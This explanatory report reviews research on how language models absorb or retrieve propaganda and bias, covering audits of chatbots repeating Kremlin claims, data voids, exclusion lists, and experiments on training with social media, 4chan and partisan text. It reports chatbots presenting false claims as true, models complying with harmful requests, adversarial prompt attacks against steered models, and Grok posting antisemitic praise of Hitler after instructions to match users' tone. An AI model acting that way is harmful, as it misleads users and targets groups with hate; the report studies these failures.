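*Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, June 2026) found that asking an open model a question in a particular language doesn't always produce answers that favour the government associated with that language. Kamińska and Klynina tested Google's Gemma 3 12B and three models that other developers had built by training it further: Lapa for Ukrainian users, Saiga for Russian speakers, and MamayLM, from the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, also for Ukraine. The researchers expected Lapa to resist Russian disinformation best and Saiga to resist it least.

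Kamińska and Klynina chose ten disputes about the war, including whether the Ukrainian government is a Nazi regime, whether Russians and Ukrainians are one people, and whether Russian forces committed atrocities at Bucha. For each dispute, the models had to divide 100% probability between the well-documented position and the Kremlin's. The researchers asked in English, Ukrainian and Russian, once with a detailed analytical prompt and once in a casual style. The table gives the average probability each model assigned to the documented position when given the detailed prompt in Russian.

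| Model | Intended users | Probability of the documented position |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | General | 70% |
| Lapa | Ukrainian | 50.5% |
| MamayLM | Ukrainian | 77.5% |
| Saiga | Russian | 78% |

Lapa gave more than half the probability to the Kremlin's position on six of the ten questions. On the claim about a Nazi regime, Lapa gave the documented position 30%, while Saiga gave it 95%. Both models listed similar facts, but Saiga labelled the Kremlin's arguments propaganda and Lapa treated them as a legitimate historical view.

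Kamińska and Klynina's results support their conclusion that a model's cultural orientation doesn't guarantee resistance to propaganda. But their "paradox", in which the Ukrainian model does worst and the Russian one best, depends on treating Lapa as the Ukrainian model. MamayLM, which also serves Ukraine, did almost exactly as well as Saiga, the Russian model.

They also argue that Saiga's resistance is strongest in Russian, but the evidence for this is weaker. They measured each model against the average of all four, so a fall in one model's scores makes the others look better. From English to Russian, Lapa's average position relative to the group fell by 9 points, while Saiga's rose by 3.5. If Lapa's own scores had fallen by 12 points and the other three models had not changed, Lapa's relative position would have fallen by the same 9 points and Saiga's would have risen by 3. Saiga may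 therefore have answered much the same way in both languages.

The wording of the prompt also mattered a great deal. In Russian, Gemma gave the view that Ukrainians are a distinct nation a probability of 75% with the casual prompt, but only 35% when it had to weigh arguments in detail, even though it wrote in that detailed answer that the evidence for the view was much stronger. Kamińska and Klynina asked every question five times, but with randomness switched off the probabilities were identical each time, so they had only ten independent questions for each combination of model, language and prompt.

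They didn't examine the models' training data, so their explanation for Saiga's answers is a guess. They suggest that its Russian training text included journalism and scholarship that argue against the Kremlin's claims. This is plausible, because people, including Ukrainians and Russians in exile, have disputed those claims in Russian for decades. The press freedom study's 37 languages don't include Russian, presumably because too many of its speakers live outside Russia. State control should have less effect on a language when many people can publish in it outside that control, so the results for Russian are compatible with those for Chinese and Vietnamese.

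All four models gave 75% to the documented position on Crimea when asked in Russian with the detailed prompt. Even Lapa always gave at least 60% to the documented position on Bucha. Kamińska and Klynina attribute these results to the amount of legal and forensic documentation on both subjects. This fits the earlier calculation that a claim is hardest to dislodge when many independent pages support it. Li and colleagues found that slanted search results can still change a model's answer about a disputed territory.

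## When a chatbot repeats propaganda, did it learn it or look it up?

When a chatbot with web search repeats a Kremlin claim, the claim may come from the chatbot's weights, a retrieved page, or a user's question that takes the claim for granted.

Four audits of commercial systems have produced figures from 5% to 71%. NewsGuard published the first in March 2025. Maxim Alyukov and three colleagues responded to it that October with *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published *GEO for Geopolitics*, by Miller, Perry and Devine. The fourth is *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a British non-profit that studies how harmful content spreads and earns money online.

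| Audit | Systems | Questions | Web search | What the headline figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Ten leading chatbots | Based on Pravda network claims, full list unpublished | Some answers cited Russian sites | Answers that repeated a false claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2 | 13, each put to every chatbot eight times | Available, but not always used | Answers that confirmed a false claim | 5% |
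| Miller and colleagues | Grok 4.20, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini, Mistral Small 3.2 and a Claude model | Based on 50 claims from one sanctioned organisation | Some answers cited web pages | Answers that endorsed a claim or treated its source as legitimate | 16.6% |
| Global Disinformation Index | Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral Large | Chosen because mainstream outlets barely cover the subject | On | Answers that repeated a claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |

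### What the auditors counted

NewsGuard's figure is the hardest to interpret because the company published neither its full list of questions nor its scoring rules. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and that it lumped together answers that repeated a false claim and answers that flagged the claim as disinformation. *Haversack of RAG*, a combative blog post by flyingpenguin, cites Swiss journalists who had NewsGuard's confirmation that a chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood in the question to count as repeating it.

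NewsGuard's scoring also affects how to interpret its later audit of ten chatbots in seven languages. According to the Social Science Research Council, the failure rate was 55% in Russian and 43% in English, but failures included non-responses as well as false claims. The rates may therefore overstate how often the chatbots repeated propaganda.

Alyukov and colleagues were stricter about what counted as support for a false claim. On April 22, 2025, they asked chatbots 13 questions in English through the chatbots' ordinary websites, from Manchester and Bern. Five questions were adapted from NewsGuard's, three were about widely debunked claims, and five matched details found only in Pravda network stories, such as one about biological laboratories in Armenia. As Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Additional methodological details appendix*, they did not control whether each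 chatbot searched the web, just as a typical user would not. Only 21 of the 416 answers supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers linked to Pravda sites, but only four of those used the link to support the claim.

Miller and colleagues took their 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Russian mercenary company Wagner, founded it in 2021, and the US and the EU have sanctioned it. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports the foundation's claim that Ukraine uses the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products. The researchers wrote prompts in English, German and French. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) gives a total of 3,000 answers, which works out at four for each combination of claim, model and language.

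In 52% of those answers the model rejected or debunked the claim in some way. In 30.9% it discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. Counting these answers as failures too would raise the failure rate from 16.6% to 47.5%. Some of the systems tested were also not ones that the public uses. OpenAI replied that the audit used a retired model available only to developers, and Mistral distinguished its raw models from its finished assistant, which has built-in reasoning.

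GDI's 70% includes answers that repeat a claim in order to question it. For example, GDI asked whether Russia had taken Volnoye, a village in Ukraine, which it had not. Claude attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation, but the answer still counted as repeating the claim. The table converts GDI's percentages into shares of all 128 answers from each model.

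| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Did not repeat the claim | 30% | 29% |
| Repeated it with a specific warning or contradiction | 42% | 14% |
| Repeated it without judging it | 8% | 23% |
| Presented it as true | 20% | 34% |

The last row comes closest to what Alyukov and colleagues counted. The two models look almost identical in GDI's headline figures, but Mistral presented a contested claim as true much more often. When GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, its answers fell into all four of the table's categories. If GDI repeated every question eight times, the 128 answers cover only 16 questions, and one or two unusual subjects could change the result a lot.

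### One chatbot, two scores

Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim in 70% of its answers when only propaganda sites have covered the subject, but in fewer than 2% when reliable outlets have too. Two auditors each ask the chatbot 200 questions.

| | First auditor | Second auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on well-covered subjects | 190 | 0 |
| Answers to these that repeat the claim | 3 | – |
| Questions on data voids | 10 | 200 |
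| Answers to these that repeat the claim | 7 | 140 |
| Headline figure | 5% | 70% |

The chatbot behaves the same way in both audits. If *v* is the share of questions about data voids, the headline figure is

*v* × (rate on data voids) + (1 − *v*) × (rate on other subjects),

so an auditor can get anything from under 2% to 70% by choosing *v*.

The choice of questions doesn't explain the whole gap between the real audits. Ten of the 13 questions in the 2025 study were NewsGuard's or matched details found only in Pravda stories, so the test wasn't easy. Even if all 21 false answers had come from the five questions about Pravda-only details, the rate for those questions would have been 13%, compared with the 20% and 34% of GDI's answers that presented a claim as true. The audits tested different systems more than a year apart, and GDI may have found topics with fewer reliable sources online.

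The wording of a question, as well as its subject, affects how often chatbots cite Russian sources. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, put neutral, biased and manipulative questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages. About 18% of the answers cited Russian state or pro-Kremlin sources, the Odessa Journal reports. The share was just over 10% for neutral questions and roughly 25% for manipulative ones. These figures include answers that cited a Russian source to contradict it.

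For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each story, and in mid-July put all 30 to six chatbots with web access. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

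NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the false premise at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the correct conclusion. Meta AI attributed one false story, about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The answer didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that no official source confirmed the story, so NPR didn't count it as a debunk.

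NPR then compared the chatbots with four search engines on the worst kind of failure, in which nothing challenges the false story. Chatbots failed this way less often than the first page of search results. The AI summaries above search results failed more often, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk the stories most of the time. Chatbots also linked to state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines did. Much of the problem with retrieved propaganda therefore seems to come from web search.

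Google objected that questions like NPR's are rare. The objection applies to the other audits too, since the auditors wrote or selected the questions. Their results show how a system behaves when someone asks about a false claim, but not how often ordinary users ask about one.

### Separating retrieved text from learned text

A link in an answer is the most obvious sign of retrieval, but it doesn't show that the model relied on the page. Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor*, a project that asks models the same questions in several languages, saved the search results behind the models' answers in September 2026. Russian state or state-linked media appeared in the results for 14 of 98 answers in Russian and none of the 98 matching answers in English. The project warns that this doesn't prove a model read or used those pages.

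Comparing the text of the answer with that of the page gives stronger evidence. Policy Genome's *Case* (2026) does this for Mistral Medium 3.5. The auditors asked the model in Russian whether Armenia's 2026 election had denied voters a real choice. In two rounds, the search tool supplied the propaganda by returning the same article from a site under EU sanctions. One answer adopted the article's arguments, repeating them in the same order and concluding that voters had largely lacked a full choice. The other cited international observers who found that voters did have a real choice, and it attributed the article's arguments to "some analysts".

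The lack of a link in an answer doesn't rule out retrieval either. During GDI's test, Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so GDI had to work out the sources from the text of the answers. An audit that counted only links would have missed some of those sources.

Turning off web search is a more direct test. If a model repeats a claim without search, the claim must come from its weights or the wording of the question. If it repeats the claim only with search on, a retrieved page is the likely cause. Policy Genome runs some of its audits both ways. In two of three test rounds without search, Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Plus confirmed in Russian that Romania had annulled the first round of its 2024 presidential election, but denied it in English and Romanian.

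A benchmark described in *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) also runs without web search. It draws on experts from Propastop, an Estonian group that monitors propaganda, and uses neutral, biased and malicious questions in English, Estonian and Russian. Recent Claude models took six of the top ten places. GDI tested a Claude model with search on and found that it repeated contested claims in 70% of answers. The two tests used different questions and scoring, so the difference in results may mean little. Still, it is what one would expect if a model had learned to reject familiar propaganda but could still repeat a new claim that its search tool found.

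Even in a test without search, a model that has never encountered a claim may accept it because the question contains it, and the answer then looks like learned propaganda. Asking a neutral version of the question, as NPR did, helps to show whether the model learned the claim or only accepted the premise.

The clearest test is to ask about events that happened after a model's training data ends. The Russian defence ministry announced the capture of Volnoye on July 19, 2026, and Mistral's answers referred to August 2026. Developers need months to train and test a model after collecting its data, so neither Mistral nor Claude is likely to have learned the claim in training. Claude said it had found the reports in Russian state media. Chatbots can also find corrections by searching. In June, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine for shelling a historic monastery that Russia had hit. When NPR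 asked in July why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

It is often unclear whether a chatbot learned an older claim in training or looked it up. The blog post on the Demos audit criticizes the audit for not checking whether the models had remembered the foundation's claims from training. That criticism is too strong for answers with links, because they cited the foundation's material through 437 different web addresses, and models are unlikely to have recited so many from memory. The criticism holds for answers without links.

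The 2025 study has a similar gap. Judging by its percentages, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, while almost all the links to Pravda sites came from Copilot. Only four of the 21 answers cited a Pravda page in support. The other 17 may have come from other websites, from the models' weights or from chatbots agreeing with the question. Alyukov and colleagues argue that the chatbots did not invent the answers at random, because several gave false answers to the same questions and none made up web addresses. But models trained on the same archived propaganda would also make the same mistakes.

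### Grooming and data voids

Alyukov and colleagues treat LLM grooming and data voids as competing explanations. If grooming had worked, they argue, Pravda links would turn up in answers to all kinds of questions. Of the 34 Pravda links they found, 14 came from NewsGuard's questions and 20 from their own questions about details found only in Pravda stories. The questions about widely debunked claims produced none. These results are good evidence of which pages a search tool finds, but not of whether propaganda in training data has changed a model.

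A larger study supports their doubts about the Pravda network. In November 2026 the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga published an analysis of 31,739 answers from AI systems about elections in Latvia and Sweden. Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* reports that only 44 of the 4,531 citations of hostile sources (1%) linked to the network. The systems cited Russia's foreign ministry, Sputnik, the Russian online encyclopedia Ruwiki and long-established Russian-language sites far more often. NDR's much smaller test of chatbots had similar results.

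In Latvia, 34.6% of the answers in Russian cited at least one hostile source, against 9.8% in English and 4% in Latvian. In Sweden the figure was 20.9% in Russian and no more than 0.6% in Swedish, English, Arabic or Somali. Arabic and Somali are also minority languages in Sweden, so the cause seems to be the Russian-language web rather than the small number of speakers. Wording mattered again, with 80% of answers about discrimination against Latvia's Russian speakers citing a hostile source, compared with 56.7% of those about minority-language rights. UA.News' *In Latvia, 34.6% of AI responses in Russian cited hostile sources* reports the study's caution that these citations alone don't prove that the systems repeated disinformation.

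A data void can shape answers without any grooming. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty* reports that a journalist at the Estonian newspaper *Postimees* asked ChatGPT about people who spread Kremlin narratives in Estonia. The answers repeatedly cited TASS, the Russian state news agency. TASS writes for human readers, but few other outlets outside Estonia cover these people, so its articles could easily dominate the results.

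But both explanations can be true, because a data void is a condition and grooming is something a publisher does. Every invented story begins in a data void, since reputable outlets rarely report that something did not happen. Mainstream outlets didn't cover Russia taking Volnoye, for example, because it hadn't happened. In Lawfare, a US site on law and security, a writer who worked on NewsGuard's audit describes false stories that the Ukrainian president bought a casino hotel in Cyprus, a villa in Tuscany and a superyacht with stolen aid. A search for his name and one of these properties is likely to return mostly pages that carry the story.

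Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda network sets out to exploit voids, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. They are probably right, but a network that translates millions of posts into dozens of languages will fill some voids without aiming to. Its pages then reach users whose narrow questions fall in those voids, even though the pages make up a tiny share of citations overall.

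Both explanations may apply to the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Its claims are so strange that few reputable outlets discuss them, and a cluster of sites repeats them, so a single source looks like many. The evidence that it designed its pages for AI systems is weaker. Miller reports that 98% of the pages the team audited gave AI crawlers unlimited permission to extract text. According to the critical blog post, a standard WordPress plugin adds this setting automatically, and the same setting appears on Demos's own page announcing the report. The audit shows that the foundation's material appears in chatbot answers, but the setting is weak evidence of why the foundation published it.

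None of these audits shows a foreign campaign overturning a model's answers on a subject that many reliable outlets cover. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce, NPR reports. Wack and other researchers also found that including fact-checking articles in training data may greatly improve models' answers. Publishing accurate text about neglected subjects could therefore help through both training and search, whether or not anyone planted the false version.

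### Would an exclusion list help?

GDI proposes an exclusion list, a regularly updated list of sites linked to hostile states that a chatbot's search tool would ignore. It tested the idea on Claude with 191 sites and 34 matched pairs of answers. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the 34 answers without the list, and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, with 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other. GDI says the sample was too small to show a difference. By a rough calculation that treats the two groups as independent, a test with 34 answers in each group could miss a real change of 20 percentage points.

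If the list really has little effect, the most likely reason is that other sites carry the same claims, as with the blocklist that Tonneau and colleagues tested. Removing the known sites from a data void may also leave the model with only the user's question, and a leading question already contains the false claim.

NewsGuard's *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection* reports a much better result. The company applied two of its datasets to commercial models as guardrails and says this "completely eliminated" false claims from their answers. Without the guardrails, leading chatbots repeated Russian disinformation in one of every five answers to the same questions. However, NewsGuard sells such data, and it tested the models on false claims it had already identified. If the datasets covered those claims, the result shows that a model can reject catalogued falsehoods,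 which is much easier than recognising new ones. GDI also has a commercial interest, since some of its funding comes from technology companies that license its exclusion list, according to the encyclopedia entry *Global Disinformation Index*.

Even a short blocklist backed by law doesn't work reliably. The EU blocked RT and Sputnik in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that a Reporters Without Borders investigation found most chatbots still give users content from sanctioned Russian outlets. A blocklist also doesn't change what a model has already learned, and a blocked site's operator can cheaply move to a new domain.

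Some excluded pages would be useful. For example, someone who wants to know what Russia's foreign ministry has claimed needs the ministry's own site. GDI accepts that chatbots can draw on state-linked and even sanctioned sites, provided that they name the source and put its claims in context. Chatbots would have to write their answers quite differently to meet those conditions. In the NATO centre's study, only 42 of the 773 answers that drew on selected Russian state media named the outlet in the main text.

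## What do models pick up from ordinary people's social media posts?

People who post about politics or football are rarely writing for AI systems, but some training corpora contain far more of their writing than of state media. State media supplied about 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in FineWeb. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports that social media and other user-written text make up about 17% of the Pile, an open corpus from 2020. The paper gives this figure only as an illustration, because the training mixtures of commercial models are mostly secret. Researchers have tested whether training on such text makes models less capable, shifts their opinions or makes them more hostile.

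### Training on popular posts

Xing and colleagues took a million public posts from X (then Twitter), written between 2021 and 2023, and separated "junk" from a control group in two ways.

| Sorted by | Junk | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Under 30 tokens, with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes | Over 100 tokens, with no engagement at all |
| Quality | Posts that GPT-4o mini judged sensational, misleading, superficial or spam-like | Posts that it judged accurate, thoughtful or educational |

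Three human judges agreed with GPT-4o mini's sorting in 76% of cases. The engagement rule ignores content, so it classifies a good short joke as junk. It also counts likes from fake accounts as much as likes from people.

The researchers then resumed the pretraining of four finished models: Llama 3 8B from Meta, and Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B from Alibaba. They trained each model for three passes over about 1.22 million tokens of posts, in mixtures that ranged from all junk to no junk. They then trained each on 5,000 example answers, because the extra pretraining had weakened its ability to follow instructions.

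The table gives Llama's scores out of 100 when the researchers sorted posts by engagement. The model had to reason step by step to answer science questions from school tests. In the long-document tests, it had to find and track details in about 4,000 tokens of text. The last column shows how far the model complies with harmful requests, so lower is better.

| Junk share of the posts | Science questions | Long documents | Harmful compliance |
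|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| No posts | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |

Answering without reasoning first accounted for 75% of the new mistakes on science questions by the model trained on short, popular posts, but only 30% of those by a model trained on posts chosen only for being short. Popularity therefore seems to matter separately from length. The training text doesn't include how many likes a post received, so the cause must lie in the wording of popular posts. The short, popular posts were angrier and much more negative than the controls, and used "I" and "me" more often, though Xing and colleagues don't claim that any of these features caused the decline.

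Llama was the most sensitive of the four models. On the science questions, its scores after training on all junk and on no junk differed by 15 points, compared with 4 to 7 points for the other models. When the researchers sorted the posts by quality instead, Llama scored 67.7 after training on junk alone but 77.6 when a fifth of the posts were good, slightly above its original score.

The study also reports that training on junk brings out "dark traits" such as psychopathy, as measured by a multiple-choice personality test. Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on engaging junk. But it also rose to 39.7 after training on the control posts, and to only 29.4 after training on an even mixture of the two, so it didn't rise steadily with the amount of junk. Qwen2.5 7B scored 1.1 with junk and 0.3 without. The evidence for an effect on personality is much weaker than the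 evidence for an effect on reasoning.

### How much of the damage could later training repair?

Xing and colleagues tried several ways to repair the version of Llama trained only on engaging junk posts. When they asked it to criticise and revise its own answers, it made more mistakes. With criticism from GPT-4o mini, it again reasoned about as often as the original model, but this relied heavily on help from a less impaired model.

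They also tried further training on up to 50,000 example answers or up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text. The example answers worked better, but even the full set, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, left large gaps.

| Points behind the original model | Science questions | Long documents | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| After junk | 20.0 | 22.9 | 27.4 |
| After the best repair | 17.3 | 9.0 | 17.4 |
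| After control posts, without extra repair | 5.1 | 4.2 | 6.6 |

Extra training recovered more than half of the loss on long documents but little of the loss in reasoning. The last row shows that some of the gap is unrelated to junk, because training a finished model on almost any new text disturbs it.

### What continued pretraining can't show

Most posts are neither viral nor ignored, so a random sample represents ordinary people's writing better than either extreme. Xing and colleagues trained one version of Llama on such a sample and another on C4, a filtered collection of web pages from Common Crawl. The two did about equally well on the science questions (66.8 for posts and 66.6 for web pages), but on long documents the version trained on posts scored 76.4 and the other 90.3. The version trained on posts also complied somewhat more readily with harmful requests. Ordinary posts therefore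 seem to do some harm that ordinary web pages don't, but not to the kind of reasoning the science questions test.

Even this comparison doesn't show what posts do inside a full corpus. The researchers trained the models on posts last, with nothing else mixed in, and used so little text that it would make up about 0.00002% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. The damage also depended on how much each training step changed the weights. When the researchers made the steps ten times smaller, the long-document score was 87.6 with all junk and 91.9 with no junk. When they made the steps ten times larger, the scores fell to 11.6 and 40.3, so even the control posts badly damaged the model.

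Xing and colleagues' results apply most directly to a company that updates a finished model with a stream of fresh posts, because those posts are mixed with less other text than they would be in pretraining. The researchers don't claim to simulate pretraining from scratch, and they warn against extending the results to platforms such as Reddit, where people often write longer arguments and explanations.

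### Do models take on the politics of their training data?

Opinions are harder to score than science questions, and researchers have mostly had to compare models with whatever text their developers used. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) is an early exception, because the researchers chose the training text themselves. They trained models on partisan news and Reddit text and measured the models' leanings on social and economic scales. The models' leanings reinforced the polarisation in the text. The leanings also carried over to hate speech and misinformation detectors built from the models, so a model's politics could affect which posts a platform flags. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because the models trained on partisan text were small and lacked the post-training that shapes chatbots.

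Later work has covered much more data, but without controlling what it contained. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) drew random samples from the training data of three open model families and used two language models to label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Training data | Stage | Political documents | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
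|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3) | Pretraining | 6.0% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3) | End of pretraining | 4.9% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pretraining | 4.5% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 6.2% | 2.55 |
| Example answers (Olmo 3) | Post-training | 2.6% | 6.28 |
| Better and worse answers (Olmo 3) | Post-training | 2.3% | 4.46 |

"Left" and "right" here follow American usage. For example, the labelling instructions treat "death tax" as a right-leaning term and "estate tax" as a left-leaning one. In a test on news articles labelled by people, the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger.

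The researchers then looked at eight policy issues, such as migration, welfare and environmental protection. If *S* documents in a corpus support a policy and *O* oppose it, the corpus has a stance of

(*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*),

which runs from −1 to 1. To get comparable scores for the models, they used 239 statements from European voting advice websites and collected 2,160 answers to each, with many different wordings. The correlation between the stances of the data and those of the model was 0.88 on average, and above 0.9 for every version of Olmo 3. Pythia's was lower, at 0.66, and not statistically significant, partly because many of its answers were unusable.

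Ceron and colleagues stress that the correlation doesn't establish a cause. It also doesn't show which corpus a model learned from. The four pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model's stances would probably match a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well as one it was. Each correlation is also calculated from only eight points, one per issue.

The bigger gap for this question is that the counts cover whole corpora, which mix news articles, blogs, forums and government pages, and don't isolate citizens' posts. The Pile has a large share of user-written text and the strongest left tilt of the four pretraining corpora, but it differs from the others in many ways, so user-written text may not explain the tilt. The post-training data, which developers select much more deliberately, leans furthest left. Olmo 3 already leaned left before post-training, though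 models at that stage answer survey questions inconsistently. A chatbot's left-leaning answers may therefore reflect what people write online, what its developer chose to teach it, or both.

*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined C4 alone. It had language models take the roles of people with different perspectives and label texts on 15 sensitive topics. The texts leaned strongly progressive on social and cultural subjects such as gender equality, abortion and LGBTQ rights, but were fairly balanced on economic topics. The models Ceron and colleagues tested tended to oppose free-market policies, so the two studies agree more clearly about social questions than economic ones. The C4 study also fine-tuned a model to see whether its answers would change, and reports evidence that the bias can pass from corpus to model. But fine-tuning concentrates the text, much as in the junk experiment,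 so this doesn't show how strong the transfer is in ordinary pretraining.

Xing and colleagues used the C4 corpus as their ordinary, clean text. Its developers had filtered out offensive and low-quality pages, but the remaining text still had a political tilt. Filtering out abuse doesn't remove opinion, and it could increase the tilt if it removed one side's arguments more often than the other's.

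### Should developers filter out abusive posts?

Developers have commonly removed toxic text from training data because a model trained on more abuse should produce more of it. Researchers have also tried to reduce toxicity in models that are already trained. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) continued the pretraining of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on non-toxic web text and, for comparison, separately on toxic text.

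However, earlier experiments found that models trained on filtered text were worse at recognising toxic language and at answering questions on most subjects. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that counted state media pages, cite these results in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They wanted to know whether training on some toxic text might even help a developer correct the model afterwards.

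The researchers trained versions of Olmo with 1 billion weights from scratch on about 20 billion tokens of C4, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five points while keeping the amount of C4 the same. They then measured how toxic the models' text was and tried several ways of correcting it. One was steering, which finds the parts of a model whose activity best separates toxic from harmless text, and shifts that activity in the harmless direction while the model writes.

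| Correction | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained without it, as advocates of filtering would expect. After any of the corrections, it was the less toxic of the two. Its advantage was tiny after training on example answers and large after steering. Raising the share of 4chan text above 10% made steering less effective, but the steered models were still less toxic than the steered C4 model.

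Li, Chen and colleagues explain this by how models store concepts. A model represents many concepts as directions in its internal activity, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap. If *v* and *w* are two such directions, each of length 1, their overlap is

|*v* · *w*|,

which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they lie along the same line. If a model has seen little abuse, its direction for toxicity may overlap heavily with directions for unrelated concepts, and pushing against it damages those too. In a toy model with 12 patterns to learn and only four dimensions, a pattern's largest overlap with any other fell sharply as the researchers gave the model more examples of it.

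Steering damages the model's other abilities, and strong steering damaged the 4chan model more than the C4 model, so weak steering offers a fairer comparison. The 4chan model under weak steering was less toxic than the C4 model under medium steering (16.3 against 28.3) and predicted ordinary text slightly better. The evidence on resistance to attacks is weaker. Attackers who searched for prompts that produce harmful answers succeeded in 46% of 200 attempts against the strongly steered C4 model and 38.5% against the 4chan one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without steering, they succeeded about 80% of the time against both.

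The experiment mixed posts into the corpus from the start, so it also helps with the question that Xing and colleagues couldn't answer. At 10% 4chan, the model read roughly 2 billion tokens of it, more than a thousand times the amount of X posts that damaged Llama. Yet a moderate amount of 4chan improved the model's results on a broad test of knowledge. The comparison is loose because the tests, platforms and models differ, but it suggests that the order and concentration of training data matter at least as much as whether the text comes from social media.

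The results don't show that a company should stop filtering. These models were far smaller than commercial ones, and the best mixture for a large model could be different. The benefit also depends on applying the steering every time. Anyone who downloads an open model can leave it out, and would then have a more toxic model than if the developer had filtered the data. Li, Chen and colleagues studied only toxicity, so their results don't show whether a model trained on more conspiracy theories is easier to steer away from them.

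### Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, published antisemitic posts on X, including praise of Hitler, while replying to users who mentioned its account in public threads. xAI also trains on public posts from X, but the episode does not prove that training on hostile posts makes a model hostile.

xAI gave a different explanation in its public apology. According to the company, a software update had brought back old instructions, which were active for about 16 hours. They told Grok to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Grok therefore imitated extremist posts in the threads instead of refusing to go along with them. xAI said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model, and that it had found the responsible lines by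 testing the instructions.

On this account, users' posts influenced Grok the way a retrieved propaganda article influences a chatbot that searches the web, and the company could stop the behaviour by changing the instructions. If the hostility had come from the weights alone, removing a few lines of the instructions would not have been enough.

The episode is still weak evidence about training in either direction. The explanation comes from xAI, which had an interest in describing the problem as small and already fixed. Grok must have learned to write antisemitic text in training, or no instruction could have brought it out, but almost any model trained on the open web can write such text. To learn whether training on X posts made Grok more willing to do so, researchers would have to give the same instructions and threads to a model trained without those posts, and xAI's explanation includes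 no such comparison.

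## Whose posts are used, did they agree, and are the accounts real?

Companies that run social networks already have their users' posts, so they don't need a crawler to collect them. X can supply posts to xAI, which belongs to the same corporate group, and Meta can train its own models on Facebook and Instagram posts. Reddit, which has no leading model of its own, sells access to its users' discussions.

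| Platform | Developer | What the developer gets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | xAI | Public posts, used to train Grok | Irish data protection regulator |
| Facebook and Instagram | Meta | Adults' public posts, comments and photos, and their exchanges with Meta's AI | Meta's announcements and a German court case |
| Reddit | Google and OpenAI | Licensed access to posts and comments | The companies' announcements in 2024 |
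| Tencent's and ByteDance's networks | Tencent and ByteDance | Data from their own users | A consultancy's article |

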